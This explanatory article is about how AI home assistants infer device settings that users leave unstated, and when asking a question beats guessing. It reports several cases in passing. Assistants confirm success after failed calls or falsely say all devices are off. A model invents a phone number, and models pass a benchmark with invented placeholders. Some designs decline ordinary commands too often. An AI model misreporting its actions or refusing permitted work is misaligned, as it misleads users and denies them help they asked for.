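# When an AI assistant fills in settings the user did not state

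## What an inferred parameter is and where its value comes from

An AI assistant that controls devices or software turns a request in ordinary words into a structured command. The command has parameters that each need a value, such as a room, a brightness or a start time. People rarely give all of these values, and the assistant often supplies the rest. A value the user gave in words is a stated value, and one the assistant supplied is an inferred value. Earlier home assistants inferred little. King, Yu and colleagues observed in *Sasha* (2024) that these assistants worked best when the user named a device and an action, or when somebody had already programmed a routine for the phrase. Language models, which learn from very large collections of text and generate text, can respond plausibly to much looser requests.

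Suppose a user says at 19:30, "Dim the lights for a film and run the dishwasher when electricity is cheap." An assistant connected to Home Assistant, an open-source platform for controlling household devices, could respond with two tool calls. A tool call is a structured command, with its parameters filled in, that a language model uses to make a device or program act. The parameters below come from Home Assistant's reference pages *Turn on light* and *Set program and options*, and the values are illustrative.

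| Tool call | Parameter | Value | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on light | target area | living room | Inferred: "the lights" could be in any room |
| | brightness | 30% | Inferred: "dim" gives only a direction |
| | colour temperature | 2700 kelvin, a warm white | Inferred |
| Set program and options | device | the dishwasher's identifier | Stated: "the dishwasher" |
| | active or selected program | active | Stated: "run" |
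| | program | eco, 50 °C | Inferred |
| | start, in seconds from now | 5,400, which means 21:00 | Inferred, from peak hours of 16:00 to 21:00 |

The start time depends on the peak hours, but the call has no parameter for them. The model takes them to be 16:00 to 21:00, calculates that 21:00 is ninety minutes away, and puts only the delay of 5,400 seconds into the call. Anyone who reads the call later sees the delay and has to work out the tariff behind it. The call also omits many options, including half load, extra drying and a hotter hygiene cycle, and for these the machine uses its program's defaults.

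### How much a request leaves open

An under-specified request leaves open the device, the action, a setting or the condition that triggers the action. King and colleagues order requests by how much they specify. "Turn on the kitchen light at 8am" states the device, action and time. "Lighten up the kitchen in the morning" hints at all three without fixing any of them. "Help me wake up" hints at none, so an assistant could respond with lamps, blinds, music or coffee. SimuHome, a simulated home in which Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) test language models, similarly includes both a request for a fan speed of "one hundred percent" and the remark that a room feels too stuffy.

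The film request falls in the middle of the range because the devices are fairly clear but almost every setting is missing. Even the best-specified example, "Turn on the kitchen light at 8am", omits the brightness and colour and leaves unclear whether the user means tomorrow or every day. Home Assistant lists eleven optional settings for turning on a light, several of them alternative ways to give a colour, and users do not state them all when they make a request.

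### How a language model fills the call

A developer first gives the model each tool's name, purpose and schema, which is a formal list of the parameters, their types, and which of them the call requires. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that these definitions go into the system message, a block of instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. Home Assistant adds the devices that the household has chosen to expose. From the request, the description of the home and the list of parameters, the model writes a tool name and a set of arguments, usually in JSON, a common notation for structured data. The application reads this text, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then replies to the user.

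The model generates the 30 in the brightness slot as text, like any word in the reply. The names of things influence it a good deal. In King and colleagues' prototype, the model received a JSON list of rooms, devices and settings, and the name "lamp" conveyed both the device's function, giving light, and the word's associations, such as reading and mood lighting.

The model can also get the unit wrong. Home Assistant accepts brightness as a percentage or on a scale from 0 to 255. In January 2025 a user reported in the forum thread *Google Generative AI uses wrong brightness value for lights* that a Google model used the 0-to-255 scale where the tool expected a percentage. The call failed, but the assistant still gave an affirmative answer. This is one household's log from an early setup, but it shows that the spoken reply is poor evidence of the value sent.

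The schema determines which slots the model has to fill. The dishwasher call requires the device and the choice between active and selected program. The program itself is optional, but a call with neither a program nor any option produces an error. The light call requires only a target, and if the model omits brightness and colour, the lamp returns to its previous values for both. Leaving a slot empty therefore still has an effect, which is often wrong when the user has said "dim the lights".

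When a required value is missing, the model can ask or guess. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* documentation has an example in which the user asks only "What's the weather?" and the model fills in "New York, NY" and "fahrenheit". Anthropic says its Opus models are much more likely to notice the missing value and ask for it, while its less capable Sonnet models might ask or infer a reasonable value.

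Developers can unintentionally make the assistant more likely to infer a value. OpenAI's strict mode, which makes calls adhere to the schema, requires developers to mark every parameter as required. Unless the developer includes null among a parameter's permitted values, every call must contain a value for it, even if the user gave none. Developers can also force the model to call a tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the model then writes no ordinary text before the call, even if the prompt asks for it. This prevents the assistant from asking a clarifying question to obtain a missing value before it acts.

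An ordinary tool call does not record which values the user stated. In Home Assistant's developer documentation, a tool call consists of the tool's name, the arguments, an identifier and a marker for calls that run outside the platform. The call in Anthropic's example would have been the same if the user had specified New York and Fahrenheit. A person can therefore reconstruct the last column of the table above from the conversation, but the software that dims the lamps receives only the values.

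Some interfaces, however, do indicate when the user gave no exact amount. When a user tells Alexa to change the volume, the command to the speaker includes a field that is false if the user specified the amount and true otherwise, according to Amazon's *Alexa.Speaker interface*. Google's *BrightnessRelativeCommand* accepts either an exact percentage or, for an "ambiguous amount", a weight from 0 to 5 with a sign for the direction. In Google's *Smart Home Brightness Trait Schema*, "Dim my light a little" becomes −1. The device's own software, rather than the assistant, then has to infer a brightness from −1.

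### Where an inferred value comes from

For the lamps, the model should start from their current state, because "dim" means darker than now. A setting of 30% dims lamps that are at 80% but brightens lamps that are already at 20%, which contradicts the one thing the user said about the light. The model therefore needs the current brightness, but it may not have it. Participants in the forum thread *LLM Static Context* found that Home Assistant's standard description of the home omits brightness, so the model has to make another call to get it, which one participant found slow. Device state is less useful for the tariff, because a sensor on the dishwasher door detects only whether the door is closed, not the price of power.

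The user's history can affect both. *AIoT Smart Home via Autonomous LLM Agents*, by Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, describes SAGE, a Samsung prototype from the GPT-4 period. SAGE stores past commands, retrieves those most similar to the present request, and combines them with a profile it compiles from daily summaries of the user's preferences. If the user asked for 20% during last week's film, a system like this has a reason to choose 20 over 30. The same memory may hold the user's remark that power gets cheap at nine, which was correct at the time but may no longer be.

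A default is a value that somebody fixed in advance and that applies when nobody chooses another. A lamp's manufacturer can set one, and so can the household. Home Assistant, for example, lets users write their own turn-on brightness and colour into a configuration file. The platform also offers a ready-made rule for cheap electricity, which users are meant to adapt. It starts the dishwasher when the price drops below 0.10 between 22:00 and 06:00. Copied unchanged, the rule would never run at the prices in PG&E's *Residential rate plan pricing*, the March 2026 price list of a large Californian utility, because none is lower than 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would not run on weekdays in Ontario either. The Ontario Energy Board's off-peak price from November 2025 is 9.8 cents, just below the threshold, but on weekdays it begins at 19:00, three hours before the rule's window opens, and the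 rule reacts only at the moment when the price crosses the threshold.

If nothing about the home indicates a value, the model falls back on what is typical in its training data. *Get ready for a party* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper that argued models such as GPT-3 can use their general knowledge to turn a vague phrase into device settings. A figure like 30% for a film presumably comes from that knowledge. But what is typical depends on who was writing. Home Assistant's own example of dimming a kitchen light in the evening sets it to 80%, and several of its other examples use 60%.

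Peak hours of 16:00 to 21:00 are typical in the same sense, and they are correct for one common PG&E plan. They are wrong for customers on the optional tariff in Seattle City Light's *Residential Time of Use Rate Coming May 2026* (2026), whose peak runs from 17:00 to 21:00, Monday to Saturday. In the City of Palo Alto's *Time-of-Use Rates*, the peak does run from 16:00 to 21:00, but the lowest rates apply from 9:00 to 15:00, not at night as many people would expect. A dishwasher that starts at 21:00 there avoids the most expensive hours but misses the cheapest.

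The remaining source of a value is a fact the assistant looks up. OpenEI, a public database of US electricity tariffs, lists entries with their effective dates, including a PG&E plan effective 27 March 2026. Other households have a live price feed. In the forum thread *Advice on automating dishwasher start time based on dynamic energy prices*, a user posted code that reads prices from a sensor, finds the cheapest five hours between 20:00 and 07:00, and converts the result into seconds for the dishwasher's start parameter.

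Even a look-up rests on a further value, namely which tariff applies to this household. PG&E alone gives several answers:

- On the E-TOU-C plan the peak runs from 16:00 to 21:00 every day.
- On E-TOU-D it runs from 17:00 to 20:00 on weekdays only.
- The tiered plan has no peak hours, and its price depends on how much the household has already used.
- On EV2-A, a plan for owners of electric cars, the peak ends at 21:00, but in summer the price then falls only to 43 cents and reaches 23 cents at midnight.

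An assistant that has the right utility but the wrong plan can give a wrong answer that is confident and well sourced. It helps if the application stores the plan and inserts it with ordinary code. OpenAI's general advice to developers is not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. But no database holds the right brightness for a film, because that depends on who is watching.

### What kind of value it is, and what an error does

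Brightness is a preference value, so it is right only if this user likes it, while peak hours are a factual value that doesn't depend on what the user likes. An assistant can correct the peak hours from a tariff table, but to correct a preference value it needs the user's input or good evidence about the user. Some parameters mix the two. Whether 21:00 is a good time to start the dishwasher depends on both the tariff and whether the user minds it starting ninety minutes into the film.

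Errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A user sees within a second that a room is too dark and can say "brighter", but a wrong peak hour has no visible effect in the kitchen. Los Alamos County's *New electric rates begin July 1* (2026), an announcement of 26 June, shows how long such an error can last. The county automatically moved residents to a tariff with on-peak hours from 17:00 to 23:00, and the change first appeared in their August bills. A dishwasher that starts at 21:00 there uses power at 19.7 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 11, and a model whose training ended before the announcement could not have learned the new hours in training. The bill does not list the dishwasher separately, so the user may never trace the extra cost to the assistant. Errors in preference values can also stay hidden, since a user who would have wanted the intensive program may never learn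 that the eco program ran.

The model also infers whether a request applies once or repeatedly when the wording leaves this open. "Run the dishwasher when electricity is cheap" could mean tonight or from now on. If the model infers that the user means tonight, the assistant schedules a single run. If it infers that the user means from now on, the assistant creates an automation rule, which is a stored instruction to perform an action each time a trigger occurs.

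Suppose a household is on PG&E's E-TOU-C plan, where a kilowatt-hour costs 12 cents more at peak in summer and 3 cents more in winter. The assistant assumes the plan is E-TOU-D and starts the dishwasher at 20:00, when E-TOU-C still charges peak rates. If the cycle uses one kilowatt-hour, the mistake costs at most 12 cents that evening. If the assistant applies the same setting every evening from June to September, it costs up to about $15. That is still a modest sum, but by then the user has probably forgotten that anyone chose the start time.

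A rule can also start out correct and become wrong. SAGE handles lasting requests by writing a small program that checks a condition every few seconds and runs the command each time the condition becomes true. A fixed hour in the condition stays in force until somebody edits it. In Ontario, 11:00 to 17:00 on weekdays is mid-peak in winter but not in summer, so a rule written in January to allow mid-peak running needs new hours in May.

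## The case for filling in the value and acting

When a user leaves out a setting, the simplest policy is for the assistant to choose a reasonable value, carry out the command and let the user correct the result. The argument for this policy starts with how people talk to each other.

### What a listener can supply

People leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which each person gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six, and to do so reasonably quickly. On this account, "dim the lights for a film" is a complete request, and an assistant that responds by asking for a percentage and a colour temperature is a poor helper.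 Grice added the condition that nothing suggests the helper is an incompetent meddler.

Users also could not state everything they assume. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) discusses John Searle's example of a diner who orders steak with fried potatoes without adding that the steak should come to the table rather than to the diner's house, or that it should not be encased in concrete. Searle argued that the list of such assumptions is endless, and that any sentence that spells one out depends on others. Jerrold Katz disagreed, holding that a speaker could in principle put the whole meaning into words, but even he regarded doing so as "wasteful verbosity". An assistant that acted only on stated values could therefore hardly act at all. However, people do not all assume that lights for a film should be at 30%, as they all assume that a steak should not be encased in concrete.

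Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, give the argument a mathematical form. Let M be the meaning the speaker intends and C the context. The entropy H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m) measures in bits how uncertain a listener is about the meaning, and H[M | C] measures the uncertainty that remains once the listener takes the context into account. Whenever the context is informative,

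H[M] > H[M | C]

and an efficient speaker leaves out whatever the context already supplies. Suppose "the lights" could equally well mean the lights in any of four rooms. The uncertainty is then two bits. If the user is sitting in the living room, and this makes the living room 90% likely and the other three rooms equally unlikely, the uncertainty falls to about 0.63 bits, and naming the room would mostly repeat what the listener knows. Listeners make such inferences quickly and cheaply, while articulating every detail is slow, so it makes sense for the listener to do the work.

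The proof assumes that speaker and listener have similar models of the world and are equally able to use the context. Assistants often don't meet this condition. Sasha, the home assistant that King and colleagues built for their 2024 paper, did not know where in the home the user was. For such a listener, the uncertainty about "the lights" stays at two bits, but the user, who knows where they are, still omits the room. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes more broadly that people leave out of their requests what seems obvious to them, even when the listener could reasonably understand the request in several ways.

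*PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as people shorten their requests to a familiar listener. Simulated users first gave the room, device, operation and values, then left out the room, and finally left out the operation and values too. At that last stage GPT-4o, a 2024 model, carried out the intended operation about 3% of the time at best without the household's past dialogues, and 76% of the time when it could retrieve them. The test is harsh because the researchers gave each user distinctive preferences and counted any other value as wrong, however sensible. But it shows how much the listener's skill in Grice's account depends on a shared past.

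Sometimes even a person could not tell from the context what the user means. In 2023 tests, King and colleagues gave GPT-3 the remark "I am tired", which could come from somebody going to bed or somebody with a deadline. The model usually turned on every light in the home, and three researchers rated nearly all of its responses poor. It did not ask what the user meant or leave the devices alone. When the remark became "I am tired and I need to work", all ten responses were good.

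### Many settings, and none of them empty

One household request can involve many values. A participant who tried Sasha said only, "My parents are coming to visit." Sasha set the lights in four rooms to a warm brightness, turned the television off, played jazz, started the coffee machine and the cleaning robot, and opened the curtains. It chose whether nine things should be on, off or open, a brightness for each of four rooms and a genre of music, which makes fourteen values without counting the colours of the lights. Asking for each one would take longer than the user would need to walk round the house. The participant was delighted and said, "I feel like it thought of everything in one command." Another participant could not choose between coffee and tea and told Sasha to pick one, so asking which they wanted would have defeated the purpose of the request. Some tests of home assistants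 now penalise needless questions, and *SMH-Bench* (2026) counts a clarifying question as a failure when the request is already clear in context.

An assistant that leaves the lamps at 80% determines the brightness for the film just as much as one that dims them to 30%. The same applies to devices the user never mentioned. When a participant told Sasha "I'm going to bed", it turned off the lights and television in the living room and entry but left the kitchen light on, and the participant had to ask for that separately. From her point of view, Sasha had chosen the wrong setting for the kitchen light.

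Inaction has consequences, but it does not follow that a guess is better than the present setting. The user can usually see the present setting and may have chosen it. If lamps stay at 80% while the assistant asks a question, the user waits a few seconds, whereas a coffee machine that starts by mistake uses up the coffee. Whether acting is better therefore depends on how often people like the assistant's choices.

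### How people rated the filled-in plans

King and colleagues collected the early evidence on this. They wrote 40 under-specified commands based on popular routines from IFTTT, a service for linking devices with if-then rules. Eighteen were requests for immediate action, such as "make it cozy in here", and 22 required an automation rule, such as "help me lower my power bill". The researchers paired each command with three model homes: one with only smart lights, one that added climate control and entertainment, and one that also added security devices, a robot vacuum and other appliances. GPT-4, a 2023 model, produced a plan for each of the 120 combinations. Twenty people, aged from 18 to over 65, then each read 30 plans, rated how satisfied they would be on a five-point scale, and explained why. This produced 600 ratings, five for each plan.

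Raters consistently gave high marks to 47% of the plans and were divided on 40%, which leaves about 13% with consistently low marks. "High" means above the average for all plans, with less disagreement than average, so 47% is not the share of plans that satisfied people. The share of ratings that were "very satisfied" happens to be similar, at 275 of 600, or 46%.

Some of the plans people liked were elaborate. In the home with only lights, GPT-4 answered "help me lower my power bill" with a rule that turned off the lights in any room after 15 minutes without motion. In a home with more devices, it answered "help me wind down" by dimming two rooms to a warm colour, switching off the other lights and the television, lowering the speaker's volume and setting the thermostat to 68 °F. One rater thought the AI's idea of how to wind down was better than their own.

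The plans that divided people involved a debatable choice. When GPT-4 was asked to "let the guest in" at the home that had no smart lock, it turned on the entry light at 60% brightness. One rater thought this was the best use of the available devices, another was very unsatisfied and wanted the assistant to admit it could not do the task, and a third was neutral.

From the raters' explanations King and colleagues identified seven kinds of failure.

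| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Acts although no device suits the goal | "Stop cleaning after sunset", in a home with no cleaning robot: the plan tells the speaker to stop cleaning |
| Omits a suitable device | "Make it less stuffy in here": the plan sets the thermostat to 70 °F but ignores the diffuser |
| Uses an extra device | "Give me some privacy": the plan turns off the lights as well as the audio, and the rater wanted the lights on |
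| Uses a device that does not exist | "Don't clean when people are here": the plan turns off a robot the home does not have |
| Chooses a wrong setting | "Make it cozy in here": the plan lowers the speaker's volume, however quiet it already is |
| Chooses a poor sensor | "Don't clean when people are here": the plan relies on motion in the entry to detect people |
| Chooses an illogical or vague trigger value | "Turn the heat off when it's hot outside": the plan waits until "the weather is hot" |

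The most important failure when inferring values is choosing the wrong setting, which often happened because context was missing. For example, full brightness may be fine in the afternoon but unpleasant at midnight. The rater who objected to turning the speaker down wanted a specific volume, because a speaker that is already quiet could become inaudible.

When the home could meet the user's goal, the most common failure was including extra devices. The assistant inferred a setting for a device the user did not want it to touch, such as turning on the television along with the speaker. The problem was worse in homes with more devices, because the model had more of them to include.

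Trigger values failed in two ways. Some were illogical, such as a rule that turns the lights off at sunset, just when people need them. Others were too vague to use. In the heating example, GPT-4 copied the user's word "hot" into a slot that needed a temperature, so the plan looked complete even though GPT-4 had not inferred one. One rater pointed out that somebody would still have to define "hot".

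Raters were harsher about plans that acted when the home had no suitable device. King and colleagues compared each plan's average satisfaction with whether it acted without a suitable device, using Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and shows how far two rankings agree. The value was −0.42, a clear negative relationship. Raters were more lenient about a doubtful setting on the right device. This distinction helps the case for filling in values, because the assistant can check for a suitable device before it chooses any settings.

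Sasha makes this check first. It prompts the model to consider whether any device in the home is relevant to the command. If none is, Sasha tells the user and invites them to explain further. Otherwise, it selects devices, chooses settings, acts, and describes what it did so that the user can criticise the result. In tests on the same 40 commands and three homes, the check reduced the rate of acting without a suitable device from 16% to about 1%, but Sasha wrongly declined about 4% of the time, which the simpler prototype never did.

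A cautious design can also decline too often. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) rebuilt Sasha on Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model that runs on a cheap home computer. On 30 ambiguous commands, such as "I want to relax", it succeeded only 30% of the time, largely because it declined to act. Three designs more willing to act scored between 84% and 93%. This is weaker evidence for acting than the gap suggests, because no users took part and a second language model judged the results, accepting any appropriate plan. The design that scored best on ambiguous commands also turned on unwanted devices for 38% of direct commands, where the user had already named the device and the action. In normal use, Lim and colleagues' own assistant shows the user its plan for approval before acting on an ambiguous command.

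### Seven people in a test home

King and colleagues wanted people to experience Sasha's plans being carried out, not just read them, so they equipped a large laboratory with smart lights, curtains, a fan, a coffee pot, a kettle, a speaker, a television and a "cleaning robot". Seven people each used Sasha there for 30 to 45 minutes. They acted out coming home, a morning routine and a party, and then scenes from their own lives, phrasing their commands however they liked.

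The seven participants gave 198 commands, an average of 3.39 for each goal. The average ranged from 1.5 in the easiest scenarios to 8 for a participant who asked Sasha to cheer her up. King and colleagues had told participants to continue until the devices supported the goal well enough, so the average measures effort rather than success. Participants used feedback to change a plan roughly once in every four commands (a rate of 0.27). Sasha rejected 6% of commands, typically ones like "Goodbye, Sasha" that contained almost nothing it could act on.

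Defenders of acting can reasonably point out that most plans drew no correction and many corrections were short. When one participant called a change of music at the end of a party "a bit jarring", Sasha switched from ambient to folk, and he was happy. Acting first gave him something specific to react to, and he would probably have struggled to name the right genre in advance.

Corrections did not always work, however. A participant asked for "a cooler tone" from the reading lamp, and Sasha turned it deep blue. She laughed and said it was too cool, so Sasha turned it deep red. She said that was a little too red, so Sasha mixed in some green and blue, and the lamp went pink. For lamps, a cooler tone ordinarily means a slightly bluer white, but Sasha had treated it as a request for a colour. Brightness is easier to correct because it can only go up or down, so each correction narrows the range.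 A colour can be wrong in several directions at once, and a user who says "too red" has not said which colour to move towards. Acting first and letting the user correct the result therefore works much better for settings like brightness.

Two participants' reactions to a cleaning robot show a difficulty that correction within one session doesn't resolve. One participant, who was going out, asked Sasha to make sure everything was off. Sasha replied that all devices were off but left the robot running. The participant wanted it off in case something went wrong while she was away. Another participant said he was leaving for work, and Sasha started the robot, as he wanted. King and colleagues present these as opposite preferences. The first case is partly a plain error, since "everything" was a stated value and Sasha's report was false. But the second participant had not mentioned the robot,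 and if the first had said only that she was leaving, the same guess would have displeased her.

### What carries over to a real home

Twenty raters and seven participants are too few to estimate how often people in general would accept a filled-in value. The researchers recruited them by email and word of mouth. In the laboratory, a researcher typed the commands and asked participants to disregard the considerable delays. In separate tests with GPT-4, Sasha's full chain of steps took an average of about 15 seconds per command, which is slower than the prompt help Grice described.

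The setting also removed most of the consequences of a wrong guess. Nobody paid an electricity bill, and no housemate objected to the music. The robot could not clean, and when Sasha switched it on, a lamp lit up beside it. When a participant said that a friend had been sick in the kitchen, Sasha sent the robot to clean up. The participant at first thought this was a good idea, then realised that a real robot of that kind would spread the mess.

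Neither study tested a factual value such as the peak hours of an electricity tariff. The plan for lowering the power bill used a motion sensor, and raters judged whether it sounded sensible without seeing a bill. The hands-on sessions covered only immediate goals, so no participant lived with an automation rule for even a day. Nearly everything Sasha got wrong could be seen or heard within seconds, and acting first does the least harm when mistakes are that easy to notice.

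GPT-4's mistakes are a poor guide to those of a current model. Some of the corrections also reflect Sasha's design rather than the policy of acting. Sasha had no memory beyond the last exchange and did not consider how the devices were already set. King and colleagues attribute part of the feedback to this, and a system with access to the devices' current settings can avoid oversights like the forgotten kitchen light.

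Raters will probably disagree about newer models' plans too, because people want different things. A more capable model may stop telling speakers to clean, but it cannot find one brightness or one robot schedule that suits everybody. The exact figure of 40% matters less, since it depends on how King and colleagues divided the plans. Raters will probably also still dislike pointless actions, even if current models take fewer of them. And the studies show that a language model can turn a vague phrase into settings that many people like, without anyone programming the phrase beforehand. That is enough to justify acting on a reasonable guess when the setting is visible and the user can easily reverse it, such as the brightness of a lamp.

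Filling in a value first and inviting comments afterwards is not enough for a rule that runs later. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, a 2026 study of spoken reminders, criticises Sasha for handling missing triggers and actions this way. Some participants asked for a reminder by saying only "turn off the stove", without a time or condition. An assistant could pick a plausible moment, such as ten at night, and confirm that it had set the reminder. If the user meant the moment of leaving the house, they would discover the mistake only after going out with the stove on.

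## The case for asking first, and what a question costs

The stove reminder goes wrong because only the user knows when it should sound. The argument for asking first is that this is the normal situation. On this view, the user should still choose any value they left out, and an assistant that fills one in makes a decision the user didn't delegate to it.

The argument for asking first is strongest when nothing in the context favours one value over another. Suppose a user tells an agent (a language model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls) to add a company to a stock watchlist, but forgets to name the company. If the agent fills in "Apple", the call runs without an error, and the list gains an entry that looks like the ones the user chose. A typical brightness for a film, such as 30%, is probably close to what the user wants, but a typical company, such as Apple, is probably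 the wrong one.

Models do invent such values. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who supplied an ID and asked to set up two-factor authentication, which also required a phone number. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, concluded at the end of its reasoning that it should ask for the number, but then made the tool call with "+1234567890". On a real account, the login codes would presumably have gone to a stranger or to nobody.

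A missing phone number is easy to ask for because the user knows it. Asking what someone means by "cozy" is harder, since few people could answer with a brightness percentage and a colour temperature. In *Enhancing smart home interaction through multimodal command disambiguation* (2024), Calò and De Russis had users clarify such vague words by choosing a picture or a written description, so users only had to recognise the right result, not specify it. However, pictures need a screen, and the assistant still has to infer a brightness from the chosen picture.

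### How a test removes a value

To find out whether a model asks for missing information, testers usually delete something from a complete request. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling, does this with multi-turn conversations whose correct calls are on record. In one category of 200 conversations, the testers remove a required value from one of the user's messages, and the model should ask for it. The user then supplies the value in the next message.

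The official score can nevertheless reward a model that does not ask. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the grader compares the state of the simulated system with a reference and skips any turn where the reference contains no call. A model can therefore invent a placeholder such as "my_token", receive the real value one message later, repeat the call correctly and pass. In a home, the user would not send that next message, because they would not know that anything was missing.

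Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of these conversations in which each model asked at some point. An xLAM model, trained specially for tool calls, had an overall accuracy of 71.8% but asked in only 19.5% of the conversations with a missing value. Qwen3-8B asked in 84% of them, although its overall accuracy was 39.4%. Anyone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would pick the xLAM model, which rarely asks. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 85% and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, in 44%.

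These percentages are approximate because Zhao and colleagues identified questions by looking for typical phrases, and they counted a question wherever it appeared in the conversation. The test is also designed so that asking is always correct, because the user has the deleted value and the context does not supply it. A request like "Dim the lights" leaves out a value too, but the context often suggests a good one.

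Some models identify a missing value but don't ask for it. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B pairs of situations that differed in one fact, for instance whether the user had supplied a required value. When the value was missing, the model's reasoning identified the gap in 95% of responses, but the model asked for the value in only 65%. They then trained the model on such pairs, giving it no reward for making the call before obtaining the value. Its accuracy in the leaderboard's missing-value category rose from 37.9% to 48.8%.

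Training can also make a model too cautious. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat each step as a choice between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and saying that the request is impossible. They rewarded a small Qwen model for making the right choice, then tested it on the longer conversations in ToolSandbox. Its score on tasks with insufficient information rose from 90.8 to 96.0, but its overall score fell from 52.9 to 39.4. When the reward also took the model's confidence into account, it scored 94.4 on those tasks and 56.4 overall. The overall loss was therefore avoidable, but a test made up only of incomplete requests would not have revealed it.

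### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant should ask which company to add to a watchlist, but not about each of the fourteen settings that Sasha chose for the visiting parents. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, gave a rule for telling such cases apart in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. It read a message, estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and inferred the date and time.

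Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, G the gain if they do, and L the loss if they do not. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is better when

p > L / (L + G)

If an unwanted appointment is three times as bad as a wanted one is good, the program should create the appointment only when it is more than 75% sure the user wants it.

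The program's third option is to ask the user. Suppose being asked makes the user worse off by c, whatever the answer, and the program then does what the user says. Asking is worth pG − c, because the program acts only when the user wants the action. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/G. Acting without asking is better than asking when the expected loss from an unwanted action, (1 − p)L, is smaller than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c/L. The program should therefore ask when p is between these two thresholds.

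For example, suppose G and L are both 4 and a question costs 1. The program should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when p is between 25% and 75%, and act when p is above 75%. If questions are annoying enough to cost 2, both thresholds move to 50%, so the program should never ask, however unsure it is.

When a user says "dim the lights", the assistant can hardly do nothing, so it has to ask or act on its best guess. The choice depends on how likely that guess is to be right and how much inconvenience a wrong one would cause. Suppose a question causes 1 unit of inconvenience. A wrong brightness causes 2, because the user has to notice it and say "brighter", while a wrong oven time causes 50, because it ruins dinner. These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of a possible error matters to the decision.

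| | Brightness | Oven time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong value | 2 | 50 |
| Average cost of acting | 2 × (1 − p) | 50 × (1 − p) |
| Cost of asking, if the answer always gives the right value | 1 | 1 |
| Act when p is above | 50% | 98% |
| Cost of asking, if this yields the right value 70% of the time | 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 16 |
| Act when p is above | 20% | 68% |

Horvitz's formula also gives 98% if asking takes the place of doing nothing. A right guess about the oven saves the user one question, so G is 1. A wrong guess is as bad as 50 questions, which is 49 worse than asking one, so L is 49. The result is 49/(49 + 1), or 98%.

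An assistant should guess more readily when its questions work less well, because an unreliable question takes the user's time and still leaves a 30% chance of the wrong value. In the oven example, neither choice is then good. At 68% confidence, the expected loss is 16 whether the assistant asks or acts, and the better remedy is to improve the question, for instance by repeating the time back to the user.

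The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every wrong value costs the same, although 35% instead of 30% hardly matters and 100% would spoil the film.
- A question costs the same at any moment, including when the user is on the phone or has just put a child to bed.
- The chance that asking yields the right value does not depend on p. In practice, a value that is hard for the assistant to guess may also be hard for the user to state.
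- The assistant's estimate of p is accurate.

Asking users for factual values may be especially unreliable, since many probably don't know, for example, when their tariff's peak hours begin. The assistant may do better to ask which plan the household is on.

By the same rule, Sasha was right not to ask about fourteen settings. If each guess is 90% likely to be right, the assistant makes 1.4 errors on average. If each error is twice as bad as a question, those errors are as bad as 2.8 questions. Asking all fourteen questions would be five times as bad, and probably worse, since people lose patience. Asking first makes more sense for an automation rule, because an error can repeat. If the brightness is wrong on a hundred evenings and nobody corrects it, the error is as bad as 200 questions, so the assistant should act without asking only when it is more than 99.5% sure.

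No household assistant can measure its own confidence that exactly, and some training makes its confidence less informative. Zhou and colleagues measured the probability that the small Qwen model assigned to its own outputs. Before training, the distributions for correct and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5%. After the ordinary training for tool decisions, they overlapped by 70.2%, so the model was often as confident in a wrong decision as in a correct one. The reward that took account of confidence brought the overlap back to 35.3%. These figures concern the choice between acting and asking, not the value in a slot, but in either case a 98% threshold is of little use if the model's confidence does not distinguish its right choices from its wrong ones.

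### Whether the models' questions help

Horvitz's rule assumes that the program acts correctly on the answer it gets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, drop that assumption. They define the value of a question as

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where h is the conversation so far and z is the piece of information the agent could ask for. Q is the average result if this agent asks for z and then continues, and V is the average result if it simply continues. If the agent ignores the answer, or would have succeeded anyway, the question is worth nothing.

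The question that reduces uncertainty the most may not help the agent choose. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights of the same airline that arrive at different times. The user's favourite airline may be informative, but it doesn't help with this choice, whereas the latest acceptable arrival time could settle it. Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical example, in which an agent is rewarded for predicting a coin toss and can learn either the result or an unrelated number that is equally likely to be any of eight. Learning the number removes three bits of uncertainty but leaves the chance of success at 50%, while learning the result removes only one bit and raises the chance to 100%.

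Huang and colleagues estimated g by running an agent several times from the same point in a conversation with the same simulated user. In some runs the agent first asked a particular question, and in others it continued as it otherwise would. They took the difference in average score as the question's value. They used these differences to train both the agent and a small program that predicts the value of each possible question. The finished system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent proceed.

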